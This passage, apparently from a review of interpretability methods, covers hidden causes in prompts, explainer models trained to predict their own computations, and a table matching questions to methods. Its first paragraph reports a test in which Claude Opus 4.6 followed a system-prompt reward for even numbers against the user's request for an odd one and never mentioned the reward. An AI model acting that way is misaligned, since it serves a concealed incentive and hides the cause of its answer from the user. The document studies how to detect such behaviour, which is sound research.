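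However, removal can reveal a hidden cause that is in the prompt. In another test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number, which is enough to identify the cause.

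Internal analysis gave further evidence about how the formula worked. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of one activation, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This made odd answers much more common. The result suggests the model represented which numbers earned a reward and used that information to choose its answer.

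### Training a model to predict its own explanations

All these methods require specialists to run experiments and interpret the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried training a model to state the results directly. They kept the model under study unchanged and trained a copy of it, the explainer, on three tasks:

- describing what a latent responds to
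- predicting how the answer changes when researchers patch an activation
- predicting how the answer changes when they remove a hint from a multiple-choice question

For comparison, they trained a different model on the same tasks. The table shows how often the explainers' predictions about Qwen3-8B were completely right, in percent:

| Explainer | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
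| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The researchers chose questions so that removing the hint changed about half of the model's answers, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Asking a model whether a hint influenced it is therefore unreliable.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. The hint task is weak evidence for this, because a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question, and doesn't need to examine its activations. Patching is a better test, but the copy's advantage was smaller on it.

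The results for describing latents also suggest that similarity is what matters. On latents from Llama-3.1-8B, the older but closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well as a trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B itself, scoring 77.0 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions, compared with 76.2 for the copy. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

Like Jevidence, these explainers learn from the results of experiments and then predict the results of new ones. Their explanations could take much less computation and be easier for nonspecialists to use, but about one in six predictions about removing a hint was at least partly wrong. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

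### Choosing a method

Analysts often want to know why a model made a particular mistake. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, looked for the first wrong token in a failed response and a replacement that would have led to a correct response. They divided the difference between the two tokens' logits among the input tokens and internal activations. They found suitable pairs for 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Even for these pairs, the scores were informative only in some cases.

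The table matches common questions to methods:

| Question | Method | Evidence needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentences did this answer depend on? | Leave-one-out or ContextCite | Output probabilities, or many sampled answers | Sentences with the same information can hide each other's effects |
| Did the answer depend on something missing? | Add it and run the model again | The same | The analyst has to guess what to add |
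| Which positions did a head read from? | Attention weights | Access to the model's internals | A large weight may have little effect on the answer |
| What intermediate steps led to the answer? | Attribution graph, followed by interventions | Internals and a trained transcoder | The graph may omit the important part, especially if it involves attention |
| What makes this latent active? | Input attribution to its activation | Internals, or removals that measure the latent | The latent may not affect the output |
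| Which internal units produced this output? | CODEC or another gradient method, followed by ablation | Internals and gradients | Gradients can misjudge large changes |
| Does the model represent something it doesn't disclose? | Probes, latents or text descriptions of activations | Internals and an independent check | The model may not use the information, or the description may be false |
| Why did the model choose this wrong token? | Contrastive attribution | Internals and a suitable correct token | Many failures have no clear pair of tokens to compare |
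| What would an intervention do, if running it is too expensive? | A trained explainer | Results of many earlier interventions | Predictions can be wrong, especially on unfamiliar cases |
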